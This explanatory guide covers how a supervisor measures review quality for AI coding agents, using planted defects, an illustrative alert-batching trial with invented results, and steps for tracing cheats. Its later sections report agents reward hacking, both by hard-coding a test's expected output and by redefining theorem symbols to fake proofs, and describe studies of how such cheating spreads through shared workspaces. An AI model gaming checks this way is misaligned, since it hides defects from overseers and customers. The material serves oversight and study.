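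Ines should measure review time by timing the reading itself. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of pull requests at a fintech startup, instead counted the time from opening a request to its first approval by someone other than the author. That interval includes implementation time, because people open requests before the work is ready. If review time falls from 15 minutes to 3, Ines should find out why, though a longer review isn't necessarily better.

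A supervisor can't tell from the agents' success rate how much reviewing they will leave her. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Defects found after acceptance are the most direct sign of poor review, but they turn up late, and some defects are never found. Planting defects can reveal poor review sooner. Before Ines reviews a finished change, a colleague puts a known fault into it, such as a refund that is added instead of subtracted, and records the fault in a private list. If she misses the fault, the colleague removes it before release.

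### A two-week trial

Ines wants to know whether holding and batching alerts works better for her than getting them immediately. She could try each for a week, but she might simply improve with practice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Long and colleagues balanced the order across their participants, but Ines is the only one in her trial, so she has to alternate days:

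| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Immediate | Held | Held | Immediate | Immediate |
| Week 2 | Held | Immediate | Immediate | Held | Held |

Each weekday occurs once under each arrangement, so a regular Monday meeting cannot favour either.

- On **immediate** days, every question, permission request, error, unexpected delay and completion raises a banner at once, and she reviews finished work as it arrives.
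- On **held** days, requests and problems wait for a breakpoint, for at most 30 minutes. Completions wait for a digest at 16:00, when she reviews them together.
- Events in the interrupt-now class reach her immediately on all ten days.
- She runs three sessions throughout, with the same models, permission rules and form of brief. Before the trial she pairs similar tasks and flips a coin to decide which of each pair goes to which arrangement.
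- Her colleague plants two defects a day, also in pairs of similar difficulty.
- At 17:00 she rates her tiredness from 1 to 7 and records her hours.

She also decides in advance to count the arrangement as a success only if more changes are accepted and the share of planted defects she catches doesn't drop. Deciding afterward would let her pick whichever number looked best. The results below are invented.

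| | Five immediate days | Five held days |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 30 | 39 |
| Changes sent back for correction | 14 | 6 |
| Median time from event to notice | 1 min | 9 min |
| Average time blocked | 6 min | 14 min |
| Alerts that led to action | 52% | 81% |
| Missed events found later | 4 | 1 |
| Review time per accepted change | 16 min | 9 min |
| Planted defects caught | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
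| Other defects found within two weeks | 2 | 6 |
| Tasks without an outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Average tiredness | 4.6 | 3.4 |

### Reading the result

When alerts were held, fewer events went missing, Ines was less tired and throughput rose by 30%. But most of the throughput gain came from Ines accepting more changes the first time. The agents delivered almost the same number of changes under both arrangements, 44 on immediate days and 45 on held days, counting those she sent back.

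Repairing the later defects uses up the time she saved. Suppose each takes 90 minutes to find and repair. On immediate days she spent 30 × 16 = 480 minutes reviewing, and repairs add 2 × 90 = 180, which comes to 22 minutes per accepted change. On held days she spent 351 minutes reviewing, but repairs add 6 × 90 = 540, which comes to almost 23 minutes per accepted change. Her customers also ran into six defects instead of two.

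Ten planted defects per arrangement are too few to show whether the arrangement makes a difference. If it made none, and she still caught 11 of the 20, the number caught under each arrangement would differ by three or more 37% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 70% and 40%, she would need about 42 planted defects per arrangement, which would take more than eight weeks at two a day. She also knows that her colleague is planting defects, so she probably reads more carefully than usual, and both catch rates may be too high.

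Still, shorter reviews, fewer corrections and more defects all suggest that Ines reviewed less thoroughly, and looking for a cause takes little effort. The trial changed both when alerts arrived and when she reviewed. On days when alerts were held, she had about nine changes to review in one sitting at the end of the afternoon. Osmani recommends reviewing the work of several agents together to avoid having to recall the context for each one separately, but his example has four agents.

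She can therefore keep holding questions for breakpoints and change only how she reviews, doing at most four reviews in a sitting and the payment code in the morning. If the catch rate recovers over another two weeks, the late pile of reviews was probably the problem. If it doesn't, she should start fewer tasks, because she can't properly accept them faster than she can review them.

### When one bad result should prompt more checks

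One of the six later defects came from an agent that could not get a test to pass, so it wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected number. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check. Other agents may have done the same, so Ines may need to do more than fix that one change.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem whose tests included one wrong expected value, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent therefore failed that test or reported it.

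With the main model Vaid tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Agents seem to treat accepted work as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

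Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If Ines has time to check six more results, six from agents that saw the bad code would include 2.6 cheats on average at those rates, compared with 0.12 for six from unconnected agents.

Her real rates are probably much lower, because every agent in the experiments faced an impossible test. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But the preference for checking connected agents does not depend on the exact percentages, because agents that share a workspace can copy from one another and may also face the same faulty test.

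The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread in mathematical research. One agent discovered it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

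After finding a bad result, Ines can trace it in this order:

1. Check whether the test or instruction is itself wrong, and correct it.
2. List every agent that could read the bad code, whether in a branch, a notes file or a team chat. Check what they delivered after it appeared, including work she has already merged.
3. Take the bad code out of the shared workspace and warn the agents still working there. Vaid has not tested whether removal stops the spread, but warnings work best before anyone accepts the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.
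4. Give later tasks to new sessions. In one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

Shared workspaces should also change her routine sampling. Suppose 40 changes come from four workspaces, ten from each, and five are bad. If all five come from one workspace, checking one random change from each workspace gives her a 50% chance of finding a bad one. If she finds one, she can check the other nine changes from that workspace and find the remaining four. If the five were unrelated, finding one would give her no clue where to look for the others.
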